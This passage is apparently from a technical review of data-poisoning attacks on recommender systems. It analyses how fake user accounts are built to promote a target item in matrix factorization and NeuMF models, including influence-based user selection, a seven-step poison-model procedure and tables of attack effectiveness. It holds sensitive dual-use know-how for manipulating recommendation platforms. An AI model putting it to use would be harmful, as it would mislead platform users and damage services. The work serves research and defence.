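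The influential set has a much smaller advantage over using everyone. It does better in nine of ten cases, by 0.1 to 12 percent, and worse on Yelp at an attack size of 0.5 percent. Its lead is about 40 people in the music data at 0.3 percent and about eight on Yelp at 5 percent. Fang and colleagues find it "somewhat surprising" that dropping people helps, and conclude that leaving out those with little influence improves the attack. The table has no standard deviations, though, and with ten targets these margins could easily be noise.

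The paper's own weighting variant also counts against that conclusion, since it keeps all users and beats the influential set in nine of ten cases. Saving computation is probably a better reason to select 400 users, because the loss then covers 22 times fewer users in the music data and 29 times fewer on Yelp.

Aiming at 400 random users may work much worse than aiming at all users, even though the sample is fair, because the loss is sharp. Before the attack, the average target is on the lists of about 15 people in the music data, so a random sample of 400 contains on average 0.7 of them, and perhaps few people whose lists the target narrowly misses. For other users the loss is almost flat. The penalty $\eta$ then shrinks all the filler ratings together, and the final choice of fillers is close to arbitrary. This fits the finding that the random variant does about as well as PGA, whose fillers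 are random. The influential set may contain more people whose lists the target could enter. Fang and colleagues could have checked this by selecting the 400 people with the smallest gap between the target and their list, but the ablation has no such variant.

The comparison has another flaw. The default settings keep the penalty weight $\eta$ at 0.01 while the rest of the loss changes scale. In the music data, targeting all users sums 22 times as many terms, which makes the penalty relatively weaker. Weighting users by influence makes it far stronger, because those weights add up to 1. Unless Fang and colleagues adjusted $\eta$, only the comparison between influential and random users isolates the effect of which users are chosen.

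They also tested influence selection on a recommender that scores items by a random walk over a graph of users and items. For this recommender, the influence estimate is a derivative of the probability that the walk ends at the target item. Optimizing an existing attack for the 400 most influential users instead of all users improved the hit ratio in eight of ten cases. The largest relative gain was on Yelp at 0.3 percent, from 0.0256 to 0.0342, and most of the other gains were a few percent or less.

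### Easy users, hard users and measured gains

Later attacks mostly choose or weight real users by a measure closer to the hit ratio than influence is. In *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Li, Di and Chen (2022) sorted MovieLens-100K users by how highly a weighted MF model scored the target for them relative to other items, then attacked with 1 percent fake users. RevAdv's gradient was largest for the users with the lowest scores, whose hit ratio barely moved. They report the same pattern for the S-attack, which is odd because the slope of its loss falls as the target drops further behind other items. However, the gradient they measured also depends on how strongly each user's score responds to the fake clicks.

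DADA keeps RevAdv's way of computing gradients but changes the weights. A real user whose recommendation list already contains the target item gets no weight. Among the others, weight rises with the target's current score, so the attack concentrates on users who are easy to win over. A second term favours users whose scores the attack has moved least so far. DADA includes this term because, with 5 percent fake users, RevAdv's accounts clustered in one of three communities of real users and raised the hit ratio only there. Adding the term to RevAdv raised the hit ratio in all three.

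With weighted MF as the victim and 1 percent fake users, they measured how often at least one of five targets appeared in a top-10 list:

| Attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0901 | 0.0195 |
| RevAdv | 0.1017 | 0.0227 |
| DADA, second term only | 0.1078 | 0.0236 |
| DADA, easy users only | 0.1145 | 0.0253 |
| DADA, both | 0.1220 | 0.0286 |

Weighting users by how easy they are to win over roughly doubles RevAdv's gain on both datasets, and the full attack more than doubles it. The absolute improvement is small. On MovieLens-100K, the full attack reaches about 19 more of the 943 users than RevAdv does. The two terms also conflict, much like concentrating on group A and splitting the fake users in the earlier example. How far to spread out depends on how many accounts the attacker has, so one fixed trade-off constant won't suit every budget.

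Not all attacks favour the easy cases. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, a survey by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), describes one called A-ra that identifies "hard users" for a target instead. A-ra was built for federated recommenders, in which people's data stay on their own devices, and this difference in setting may partly explain the different choice of users.

Wang and colleagues' uplift method measures how each user responds by running trial attacks on a surrogate model and counting the hits. They object that DADA favours easy users without measuring how many fake accounts each one needs. An influence function estimates how the model would change if a user's ratings were removed, while uplift estimates what the attacker gains by aiming one more fake account at that user. Uplift is what the attacker needs to know, but estimating it takes many more training runs.

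### Influence estimates for fake users

Influence functions have been used more to estimate the effect of fake data than to choose which real users to target. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) introduces LOKI, an attack in which a program learns to generate fake behaviour by trial and error on a simulated recommender. An influence function estimates the effect of each injected sample, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain the simulator every time.

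*Triple Adversarial Learning for Influence based Poisoning Attack in Recommender Systems* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2021) trains three components together. A generator turns random noise into fake users, a discriminator pushes them to resemble real ones, and an influence module uses a new approximation to estimate how much each fake user helps the attack. The attack doesn't select which real users to aim at. Its objective, as Li, Di and Chen write it, sums over all real users without weights. The survey by Wang, Gao and colleagues describes a similar use of influence in Infmix, which aims to damage a recommender's overall quality and looks for the most influential accounts among the attacker's own.

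Koh and colleagues point out that an influence estimate that is too small for removing a group tends to be too large for adding one. In the last row of the two-group table, the estimate for four fake users is more than twice the real change. An attacker relying on such estimates would expect too much from a few fake accounts, although the ranking of candidate accounts might still be correct.

Later work has done little to develop Fang and colleagues' idea of picking influential real users. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) uses influence functions to alter real users' histories instead of adding fake accounts, and leaves finding the users who matter most to an attacker to future work. The trial round of attack that Mao and colleagues added in 2025 helps the attacker choose a trigger item, not users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026)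 distinguishes attacks on all real users from attacks on a particular group, but its example is female users, a group an attacker can pick without estimating anyone's influence.

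## How are fake users built against neural collaborative filtering?

To attack MF, an attacker works out how a fake rating changes the trained model, using a formula for the item vectors, a stored training run or repeated retraining. To attack NeuMF, the NCF model that joins an MF branch to a neural network branch, Huang and colleagues instead train a copy of the recommender, adjust its parameters until the target item scores well with real users, and pick each fake user's filler items from the altered copy's predictions. They credit the general approach to an earlier attack on graph-based recommenders.

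### Why not differentiate through training?

Huang and colleagues start from the same bilevel problem as the MF attacks, written for one fake user at a time. They say they don't follow its gradient because the inputs are discrete, every step would require retraining the model, and training is noisy.

An attacker can use gradients to optimize fake ratings against NeuMF because the ratings enter the training loss as labels. The model's inputs are only user and item identities, which can't be changed slightly the way an image's pixels can. If a cell has label $r$ and the model gives it a raw score $s$ before squashing it to between 0 and 1, the usual loss for NCF is $-rs+\ln(1+e^s)$, and its derivative with respect to $r$ is $-s$. A slightly higher label therefore makes each training step push the parameters a little further in the direction that raises $s$. Tang and colleagues made this argument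 in 2020 and counted NCF among the models it covers. Huang and colleagues also end up treating the ratings as the variable.

The computation needed for retraining is a more serious objection, but RevAdv's results suggest that Huang and colleagues are pessimistic in fearing thousands of rounds. RevAdv updates all fake users together and needed only 50 rounds on synthetic data, though with a small MF model. Memory is also a problem. The NeuMF that Tang and colleagues used as a victim on Gowalla has at least 7 million parameters, so storing 100 training steps takes about 2.8 gigabytes. But NCF usually trains on small batches, and with 3,000 examples per batch, 100 steps would not cover the Gowalla data once.

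Training noise is the best-supported objection. Two NeuMF models trained on the same data from different starting points give somewhat different scores, so Huang and colleagues trained the victim model 30 times for each result and averaged the outcomes. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (*Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, 2018) had the same problem when they measured how removing one rating changes an NCF prediction. They retrained several times and tested only the ratings with the largest estimated effects, because training randomness easily hides smaller effects.

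### The poison model

Huang and colleagues avoid the bilevel problem by changing what they optimize. Instead of adjusting the fake ratings and retraining, they adjust the parameters of a surrogate, which they call the poison model. It has the same structure and settings as the victim. The attack builds fake users one at a time:

1. Add a new user to the real data who has rated only the target, with the maximum score.
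2. Pre-train a fresh poison model on these data with the victim's own loss.
3. Continue training with an extra loss that lifts the target into real users' lists.
4. Read off the poison model's predicted score for the fake user on every item.
5. Multiply each score by the item's selection probability, which starts at 1, and take the $n$ items with the highest results as fillers.
6. Multiply the selection probability of each chosen filler by a constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1.
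7. Add the finished fake user to the data and return to step 1.

In step 7, the attacker also draws a star rating for each filler, as in the S-attack. In these experiments, Huang and colleagues turn every rating into a 1 before training, so the star values have no effect on the recommender and the attacker's only real choice is which items to rate.

The extra loss in step 3 starts with one term per real user who has not rated the target:

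$$l_u=\max\Big\{\min_{i\in L_u}\ln\hat r_{ui}-\ln\hat r_{ut},\ -\kappa\Big\},$$

where $L_u$ is user $u$'s current top-10 list. The term is positive when the target scores below the last item on the list, and falls as the target catches up. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far past that point the attacker keeps pushing. At $\kappa=0$ the term stops falling as soon as the target enters the list. A larger value gives the target a safety margin, which Huang and colleagues hope will also help the fake users work on other models.

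The experiments set $\kappa=1$, so the loss keeps raising the target's score until it is $e\approx 2.7$ times that of the last item on the user's list. NeuMF's scores can't exceed 1, so the loss never stops raising the target's score for users whose last item scores above 0.37. That is probably most users, since the top of a list holds the items that the model is surest about.

The loss also doesn't give more weight to users whose lists the target could easily enter. For a user whose list the target hasn't entered, the slope with respect to the target's raw score is $-(1-\hat r_{ut})$, which is close to $-1$ when the model scores the target very low for that user. RevAdv's loss has the same property, whereas Fang and colleagues' loss is nearly flat for such users.

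The complete objective for step 3 is

$$L+\lambda\Big(\|\hat r_v\|_2^2+\eta\sum_u l_u\Big),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $\hat r_v$ holds the predicted scores for the fake user. $\lambda$ sets how much the attack counts against accurate predictions. If the poison model became much less accurate than a normally trained one, it would no longer resemble any model that a service would deploy, since services check accuracy on validation data. $\eta$ sets how much lifting the target counts against keeping the fake user's scores small. Huang and colleagues use $\lambda=0.01$ and $\eta=100$, so the terms that lift the target have a weight of 1 and the penalty on the fake user's scores has a weight of only 0.01.

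They chose a squared penalty because the absolute-value penalty that Fang and colleagues used sets most scores to zero, which would make the fillers less varied. The original problem penalizes the fake user's actual ratings. Replacing these with predicted scores makes the whole objective an ordinary function of the model's parameters, which standard training software can minimize without second derivatives.

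Each fake user needs a fresh pre-training, so the number of training runs grows with the number of fake users. On MovieLens-1M, an attack with 5 percent fake users needs 302 accounts. Huang and colleagues built them five at a time, which was faster but gave up some control. RevAdv's number of training runs does not depend on the number of accounts, so the poison model doesn't always need less computation.

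### Why it might work

Step 4 is based on the idea that training makes predicted scores resemble the data, so the items a model scores highly for a user are usually ones the user has rated. If the attacker had a model in which the attack had already succeeded, the items it scored highest for a fake user would be a reasonable guess at what that user must have rated. This is a heuristic, and training on those ratings may not produce such a model.

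The extra loss can change any part of the poison model, including real users' vectors and the weights that all users share, so the model may reach a state that no small group of fake accounts could bring about.

The other reason is that the victim trains without the attack loss. At the end of step 3, the pull of the attack loss on the model balances the pull of the ordinary loss back toward accurate predictions. When the victim trains, the fake users' ratings have to replace the pull of the attack loss. A rating that the poison model already predicts well exerts almost no pull, and the method picks the fillers with the highest predictions. These fillers are consistent with the poisoned state but do little to move the victim toward it. They more likely help by changing the fake user's vector, and so how its rating of the target affects real users.

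The MF example with two taste groups shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the two possible fillers have vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and poison training has lifted the target equally with both groups. A fake user who has rated only the target gets a vector pointing the same way as the target's, so the two fillers tie. If each fake user takes two fillers, all four fake users end up at $(1,1)$, the arrangement that reached nobody at either threshold. If each takes one, the first might pick the group A filler, which tilts the target toward group A and gives that filler an advantage. A small enough $\delta$ cancels the advantage, and the next fake user picks the group B filler. At $\delta=1$, the four may all choose the same filler.

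### Testing the number of fillers and their variety

Huang and colleagues varied the number of fillers from 10 to 50, with unpopular targets and 1 percent fake users. As fillers were added, the hit ratio rose until 20 fillers and then fell on MovieLens-100K, but fell and then rose on data from the music site Last.fm. They suggest that a fake user with few fillers has little influence, while one with many may include useless items or items that compete with the target, and that the best number depends on the dataset. They also propose a version of the attack that adds fillers one at a time and stops when the hit ratio drops.

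The differences in this test are too small to support much of an explanation. At the default $n=30$, the hit ratio averaged 0.0019 on MovieLens-100K and 0.0026 on Last.fm, or about two people in each dataset, and the standard deviation across the ten targets was about as large as the average. However, the poison model beat the other attacks at every $n$, which is better evidence than the shape of either curve.

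The constant $\delta$ matters more. The predictions in step 4 are unstable when data are sparse, and since each fake user enters the training data for the next, an early mistake can recur. Lowering the selection probability of items already used makes the fake users more varied, and Huang and colleagues argue that it links the target to more items. They advise a smaller $\delta$ for sparser data. The table shows their settings, and the other rows are calculated from the dataset sizes.

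| | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 943 | 6,040 | 701 |
| Items | 1,682 | 3,706 | 1,594 |
| Share of cells filled | 6.3% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| $\delta$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Fake users at 5% | 47 | 302 | 35 |
| Filler ratings at 5%, with $n=30$ | 1,410 | 9,060 | 1,050 |

In tests of several values of $\delta$ on MovieLens-100K, with random targets and 5 percent fake users, the hit ratio was highest near 0.9. Reducing the probabilities worked better than leaving them at 1. The paper doesn't report a similar test for the $\delta$ of 0.3 used on Last.fm.

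The two values of $\delta$ have very different effects. At 0.9, an item's score is multiplied by 0.28 after 12 selections, and it must still rank among the top 30 to be selected again. The most popular filler on MovieLens-100K appeared 13 times. At 0.3, an item used once must score more than three times as high as an unused one to be picked again. No filler on Last.fm appeared more than twice, so the 35 fake users rated at least 525 different artists, a third of the catalogue. With $\delta$ this small, the attacker chooses mostly among items that no earlier fake user has used, and the poison model's ranking matters less.

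In another test, Huang and colleagues removed the rule that every fake user rates the target. Each fake user rated the 31 items with the highest predicted scores, whether or not the target was among them, and $\delta$ was 1. With 5 percent fake users on MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio for random targets was 0.0064, compared with 0.0025 before the attack and 0.0151 with the usual rule. The other attacks did not raise the hit ratio without the rule. Rating the target therefore accounts for a large part of the attack's strength, although the change in $\delta$ may explain some of the drop.

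Huang and colleagues report no results for other values of $\kappa$, $\lambda$ or $\eta$, or for an attack that skips step 3, which would be the most useful test. Without step 3, the fake users would rate items that an ordinary model recommends to a fan of the target, with no need for an attack loss. The published results therefore don't show how much of the gain over simple-rule attacks comes from poisoning the surrogate and how much from choosing plausible items to rate alongside the target and varying them.

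### Influence functions for NCF

Huang and colleagues did not compare their attack with Fang and colleagues' S-attack because that would have required an influence function for NCF, which they left to future work. But Cheng and colleagues had already derived one in 2018, to show users which ratings led to a recommendation.

They split NCF's parameters into the user and item vectors and the weights of the network. To estimate how removing one rating changes user $o$'s predicted rating of item $t$, they consider only the vectors of $o$ and $t$:

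$$\Delta\hat r_{ot}\approx\frac{1}{n'}\,\nabla_{e}\hat r_{ot}^\top\,H_{e}^{-1}\,\nabla_{e}\,\ell,$$

where $e$ stands for those vectors, $\ell$ is the removed rating's loss, $H_e$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $e$, and $n'$ is the number of ratings that $o$ gave or $t$ received. They drop the effect through the network's weights. All $n$ ratings in the dataset train those weights, so one rating shifts them by an amount proportional to $1/n$, which is far smaller than $1/n'$. On MovieLens-1M, $n'$ is usually a few hundred and $n$ is a million.

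To check the estimates, they took 100 predictions from each of two datasets, removed the rating with the largest estimated influence on each prediction, and retrained the model. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.93 on Yelp and 0.92 on MovieLens-1M, compared with 0.99 and 0.98 for MF. Each prediction's estimate took under five seconds, while a method that uses all the parameters took about 7 to 40 minutes. Estimates for every real user on MovieLens-1M would take eight hours at most, which is feasible for an attacker with one target.

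The approximation fits the S-attack less well. Under the formula, removing a rating affects a prediction only if they share a user or an item, so a person who has never rated the target item can influence only their own predicted rating of it. The S-attack also sums small effects over thousands of people. For a single prediction, the term that Cheng and colleagues drop may be 3,000 times smaller than the one they keep, but it affects all 6,040 users in MovieLens-1M, so it could be as large in the sum.

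An attacker could also use the same mathematics to compute the fake ratings themselves. Differentiating the condition that NCF's training loss has zero gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial s_{ut}}{\partial r_{vi}}\approx\nabla_\theta s_{ut}^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta s_{vi},$$

the effect of the fake user's label for item $i$ on real user $u$'s raw score for the target, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the total training loss. For MF with fixed user vectors, a derivation of this form leads to PGA's gradient. With the full matrix $H$, the fillers receive a gradient as well. NCF's loss isn't convex, so $H$ needs a small correction (Cheng and colleagues add $10^{-6}$), and the estimate describes only small changes to a label.

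No one appears to have published an attack that does this for NCF, or one that unrolls NCF's training. The nearest uses of influence functions are in other settings. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) computes the influence of every real user and trains a small neural network to predict it. It then uses those predictions to train a generator, which relies on a graph of users and items, to produce a single fake user. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* alters real users' histories instead. Choosing items by influence rather than at random improved the target's recall in top-10 lists by up to 300 percent. Influence estimates can therefore rank items usefully in some neural models, but that attack doesn't test them for fake users in NCF.

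### How much does NCF matter?

Huang and colleagues chose NCF as a typical deep learning recommender and said that such models were gaining ground because they perform better. But Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, found that NCF did not outperform well-tuned MF in the original NCF tests. They reused the published data splits for MovieLens-1M and Pinterest and trained MF with the same kind of loss and negative sampling as NCF. They measured accuracy rather than exposure of a target item, counting how often a model's top ten included an item the user had interacted with when that item was mixed with 100 random ones.

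MF reached 0.729 on MovieLens and 0.890 on Pinterest, compared with 0.709 and 0.878 for NeuMF. It beat the network branch alone at every vector length, and it led NeuMF in every setting except one on MovieLens, where NeuMF had been trained in two stages. The original NCF results also favored NCF because its inventors had picked the best training iteration using the test data. Rendle and colleagues caution that better tuning could improve NeuMF and that other datasets might give different results.

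One of their explanations also applies to poisoning. In NeuMF's MF branch, the output layer gives each coordinate a learned weight. If training penalizes the vectors but not these weights, dividing every vector by $a > 1$ and multiplying the weights by $a^2$ shrinks the penalty without changing any predictions, so the penalty no longer restrains the model. In a NeuMF trained this way, only the sampled empty cells would restrain an obscure item's vector in the directions where it has no real ratings.

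Rendle and colleagues also point out that a service can search millions of items quickly when scores are inner products, while running a network for every user and item takes too much computation for live recommendation. They note that many strong deep learning models use networks to compute vectors and an inner product to compare them. These models have no scoring network to attack, but Huang and colleagues' algorithm doesn't depend on one. An attacker could run it on any recommender that trains by gradient steps, including MF, though Huang and colleagues tested it only on NeuMF.

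### Attacks since 2025

Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey lists recommenders based on contrastive learning and on large language models among the newest targets for poisoning. Attacks on simpler neural models have become rarer. The clearest recent example that uses no graph, sequence or language model is Mao and colleagues' IndirectAD, whose victims include the autoencoders ItemAE and Mult-VAE but not NeuMF. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture, so they train a substitute model on part of the data and adjust the fake users by adversarial optimization on that model.

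IndirectAD, by Mao and colleagues, pairs the target with one trigger item in the fake profiles, whereas Huang and colleagues spread it across as many fillers as possible. The smallest IndirectAD attacks use only a handful of accounts, and if ten fake users each link the target to different items, they may not strengthen any link enough to matter. An attacker with 47 accounts on a dataset of 943 people has enough to spread the target more widely. A shared pair is also easier to notice, so Mao and colleagues tested a version in which only some of the fake users rate both items, which keeps part of the promotion effect.

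## How many real users see the item when 0.3 to 5 percent of users are fake?

Fang and colleagues found that, against MF trained on star ratings, fake users equal to 0.5 percent of the real ones can put a randomly chosen item on the recommendation lists of 15 to 23 percent of real users. At 5 percent, the item reaches 60 to 68 percent of them. Huang and colleagues attacked NeuMF trained on clicks, and with 5 percent fake users the item reached only 1 to 2.4 percent of real users. The two sets of experiments differ in the data, training loss and attack as well as the model.

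### Matrix factorization on star ratings

The HR@10 figures below come from the same full-knowledge test as the S-attack's ablation, with ten random targets and 20 fillers per fake user.

| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | PGA | SGLD | S-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.3% | 0.0017 | 0.0107 | 0.0138 | 0.0543 |
| Music | 0.5% | 0.0017 | 0.0945 | 0.1021 | 0.1521 |
| Music | 1% | 0.0017 | 0.1803 | 0.1985 | 0.2567 |
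| Music | 3% | 0.0017 | 0.3681 | 0.3587 | 0.4172 |
| Music | 5% | 0.0017 | 0.5702 | 0.5731 | 0.6021 |
| Yelp | 0.3% | 0.0015 | 0.0224 | 0.0261 | 0.0643 |
| Yelp | 0.5% | 0.0015 | 0.1623 | 0.1757 | 0.2262 |
| Yelp | 1% | 0.0015 | 0.4162 | 0.4101 | 0.4415 |
| Yelp | 3% | 0.0015 | 0.4924 | 0.5131 | 0.5429 |
| Yelp | 5% | 0.0015 | 0.6442 | 0.6431 | 0.6813 |

Early fake accounts each reach far more real users than later ones. On Yelp, raising the share of fake users from 0.3 to 0.5 percent adds 23 accounts, and the S-attack reaches about 1,870 more real users, or 81 per account. Raising it from 1 to 5 percent adds 462 accounts and reaches about 2,770 more real users, or six per account. The item formula may explain this, but Fang and colleagues don't report the target's scores, so the explanation is an inference. The target reaches a user only when its score passes that of the tenth item on the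 user's list, and many users' thresholds probably lie close together. Once the fake ratings outweigh everything else in the target's column, adding more hardly changes its vector, and the users it still hasn't reached are those whose tastes differ from the fake users'.

The S-attack does better on Yelp than on the music data at every fraction, even though an average Yelp item has more real ratings for the fake ones to outweigh. Part of the explanation may be that the same fraction means more accounts on Yelp. Across the S-attack's ten results, which range from 27 accounts on the music data to 577 on Yelp, the hit ratio rises with the number of accounts, except that 115 accounts on Yelp do better than 265 on the music data. In the item formula, the penalty on long vectors acts like a fixed number of extra ratings of zero, so it may take a few dozen accounts to overcome it on a site of any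 size. If that's right, an attacker on a much larger site with equally sparse data would need a smaller fraction of fake users.

Fang and colleagues compare their attack only with PGA and SGLD, so the table has no simple-rule attack. PGA is close to one, because its fillers stay random when the goal is promotion. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper with three of the same authors, is a better source for the missing baseline. They optimized fake users against a graph-based recommender, then added them to the training data of an MF recommender. They tested simple-rule fake users on the MF recommender in the same way. Each fake user had ten fillers, and the targets were again ten random items.

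| Dataset | Attack | 0.5% fake | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Instant Video | None | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Amazon Instant Video | Random fillers | 0.0336 | 0.4142 | 0.5771 | 0.5884 |
| Amazon Instant Video | Bandwagon | 0.0329 | 0.4142 | 0.5773 | 0.5883 |
| Amazon Instant Video | Optimized for the graph | 0.0340 | 0.4158 | 0.5767 | 0.5852 |
| MovieLens-100K | None | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
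| MovieLens-100K | Random fillers | 0.0116 | 0.0125 | 0.0144 | 0.0198 |
| MovieLens-100K | Bandwagon | 0.0116 | 0.0125 | 0.0144 | 0.0198 |
| MovieLens-100K | Optimized for the graph | 0.0116 | 0.0124 | 0.0169 | 0.0226 |

On the video data, 51 fake accounts with random fillers reach 41 percent of the 5,073 real users. The video and music datasets are about equally sparse, with 4.5 and 5.7 ratings per item. With 5 percent fake users, random fillers reach 58.84 percent of users on one dataset, almost as many as the S-attack reaches on the other (60.21 percent). So an attacker can reach more than half of all users on sparse star-rating data without optimization.

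### NeuMF on clicks

Huang and colleagues give each fake user 30 filler items. The next table shows results for random target items, ten per dataset except MovieLens-1M, which has five.

| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | Random fillers | Bandwagon | PGA | Poison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0030 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |
| MovieLens-100K | 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0035 | 0.0046 |
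| MovieLens-100K | 3% | 0.0025 | 0.0053 | 0.0055 | 0.0069 | 0.0100 |
| MovieLens-100K | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 | 0.0151 |
| Last.fm | 0.5% | 0.0024 | 0.0037 | 0.0036 | 0.0034 | 0.0047 |
| Last.fm | 1% | 0.0024 | 0.0048 | 0.0046 | 0.0050 | 0.0068 |
| Last.fm | 3% | 0.0024 | 0.0115 | 0.0104 | 0.0120 | 0.0144 |
| Last.fm | 5% | 0.0024 | 0.0216 | 0.0176 | 0.0210 | 0.0243 |
| MovieLens-1M | 5% | 0.0017 | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 |

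With 5 percent fake users, the poison model puts the target on about 12 more real users' lists on MovieLens-100K using 47 fake accounts, 15 more on Last.fm using 35, and 50 more on MovieLens-1M using 302. The attacker therefore registers between two and six accounts for each real person gained. On Yelp, the S-attack gains about 14 people per account at 5 percent and about 45 at 0.5 percent. Tang and colleagues gained two to four people per account on Gowalla, with five targets and lists five times as long.

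At the smallest fractions, the effect is hard to tell from noise. With 0.5 percent fake users on MovieLens-100K (five accounts), random fillers raised the hit ratio for only four of the ten targets, while the poison model raised it for nine. At 5 percent, every attack raised it for all ten.

Huang and colleagues also tested unpopular targets, which they defined as items with fewer than six ratings on MovieLens-100K, ten on MovieLens-1M and twelve on Last.fm. They had already removed Last.fm artists with fewer than ten listeners, so the unpopular artists have ten or eleven listeners.

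| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | Random fillers | Bandwagon | PGA | Poison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.5% | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| MovieLens-100K | 1% | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0019 |
| MovieLens-100K | 3% | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | 0.0111 |
| MovieLens-100K | 5% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.0206 |
| Last.fm | 0.5% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 |
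| Last.fm | 1% | 0.0003 | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0026 |
| Last.fm | 3% | 0.0003 | 0.0053 | 0.0044 | 0.0058 | 0.0086 |
| Last.fm | 5% | 0.0003 | 0.0118 | 0.0094 | 0.0118 | 0.0161 |
| MovieLens-1M | 5% | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.0060 |

Random fillers work less well for unpopular targets than for random targets on all three datasets. This fits the earlier point that an obscure item lacks the real clicks that would help it compete. The poison model also reaches fewer people with unpopular targets on Last.fm and MovieLens-1M, but more on MovieLens-100K, 19 people against 12.

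### "150 times" and "52.7 times"

Fang and colleagues report that 0.5 percent fake users on Yelp increase the hit ratio of a random item by 150 times. Huang and colleagues report that 5 percent fake users on Last.fm increase the hit ratio of unpopular items by 52.7 times. The attack on MF is stronger by much more than the roughly threefold difference between these multiples.

On Yelp, the attack raised the hit ratio from 0.0015 to 0.2262, so the item went from 17 people's recommendation lists to about 2,600, or 23 percent of users. On Last.fm, the hit ratio rose from 0.0003 to 0.0161, so the average target item went from 0.2 people's lists to 11, or 1.6 percent of users. The Last.fm attack also used ten times as large a fraction of fake users as the Yelp attack.

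The size of a multiple depends mostly on how close to zero the item's hit ratio started. The 52.7-fold rise started from 0.0003, which is a rounded figure, so the true increase could be anywhere from 45 to 63 times. The starting hit ratio also varied across the ten targets, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, larger than its mean. The unpopular films on MovieLens-100K started at exactly zero, so their increase has no multiple, although the attack reached more people there than on Last.fm. Random targets on Last.fm rose only 9.1-fold, but that was 15 more people, compared with 11 more for the 52.7-fold rise.

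Huang and colleagues treat the larger multiples for unpopular items as a real pattern. They argue that when an item's hit ratio rises, the hit ratios of related items rise too and compete with it for a fixed total, which they give as 1 but which is 10 when each list has ten places. An unpopular item with few related items would therefore have less competition. When gains are counted in users instead of multiples, unpopular items gain more than popular ones on only one of their three datasets.

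The gain in hit ratio, or the number of real users gained per fake account, is a fairer basis for comparison. The gain still needs care when catalogues differ in size. An average item's HR@10 is 0.0059 on MovieLens-100K and 0.0004 on Yelp, so reaching 1.5 percent of users is 2.5 times the average on MovieLens-100K and would be 38 times the average on Yelp.

### Fake ratings per real rating

The gap between the two experiments is still very large when counted in real users. One likely cause is the number of real ratings the fake ones compete with. Each fake user rates the target once, so there are as many fake ratings of the target as fake users. The table below divides this number by the average number of real ratings per item. These ratios are calculated from the dataset sizes, and the hit ratios are for random targets.

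| Data and victim | Fake users | Fake ratings of the target | Real ratings of an average item | Fake per real | HR@10, random fillers | HR@10, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, NeuMF | 5% | 47 | 59 | 0.8 | 0.0078 | 0.0151 |
| MovieLens-100K, MF | 5% | 47 | 59 | 0.8 | 0.0198 | 0.0226 |
| MovieLens-1M, NeuMF | 5% | 302 | 270 | 1.1 | 0.0069 | 0.0099 |
| Last.fm, NeuMF | 5% | 35 | 23 | 1.5 | 0.0216 | 0.0243 |
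| Yelp, MF | 0.3% | 35 | 20 | 1.7 | 0.0224 (PGA) | 0.0643 |
| Yelp, MF | 0.5% | 58 | 20 | 2.9 | 0.1623 (PGA) | 0.2262 |
| Instant Video, MF | 0.5% | 25 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.0336 | 0.0340 |
| Music, MF | 0.5% | 44 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.0945 (PGA) | 0.1521 |
| Instant Video, MF | 5% | 254 | 4.5 | 56 | 0.5884 | 0.5852 |

The ratio of fake ratings on the target to real ratings on an average item is higher with 0.5 percent fake users on the music data than with 5 percent on either MovieLens dataset. Most items have fewer ratings than the average, so for a typical random target the fake ratings outnumber the real ones by more than the table shows. The order of the datasets should still be about right.

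The two rows for MF on MovieLens-100K and Instant Video at 5 percent are the best evidence that sparsity matters, because Fang, Yang and colleagues used the same kind of recommender, recipe and fraction of fake users on both. With random fillers, the attack reached 2 percent of users on MovieLens-100K, the denser dataset, and 59 percent on Instant Video. Fang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fake users giving the target a dense column of ratings, which leads MF to recommend it widely. An average item in Instant Video has fewer than five ratings, so 254 five-star ratings would make almost any item stand out, while 47 more ratings on MovieLens-100K still leave many films with fewer ratings than average. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) reports that a different kind of attack, which makes small changes directly to the latent vectors, also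 does less damage when the data are denser, and attributes this to stronger dependence among users and items.

The loss function is the other candidate, because people who never rated the target count against it only when the model trains on clicks. They supply what Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, calls weak negatives. The original version of *Neural Collaborative Filtering* draws these negatives uniformly at random, in a fixed proportion to the observed clicks. If there are $q$ negatives per click, a pass over the data gives each item roughly

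$$q\times\frac{\text{number of clicks}}{\text{number of items}}$$

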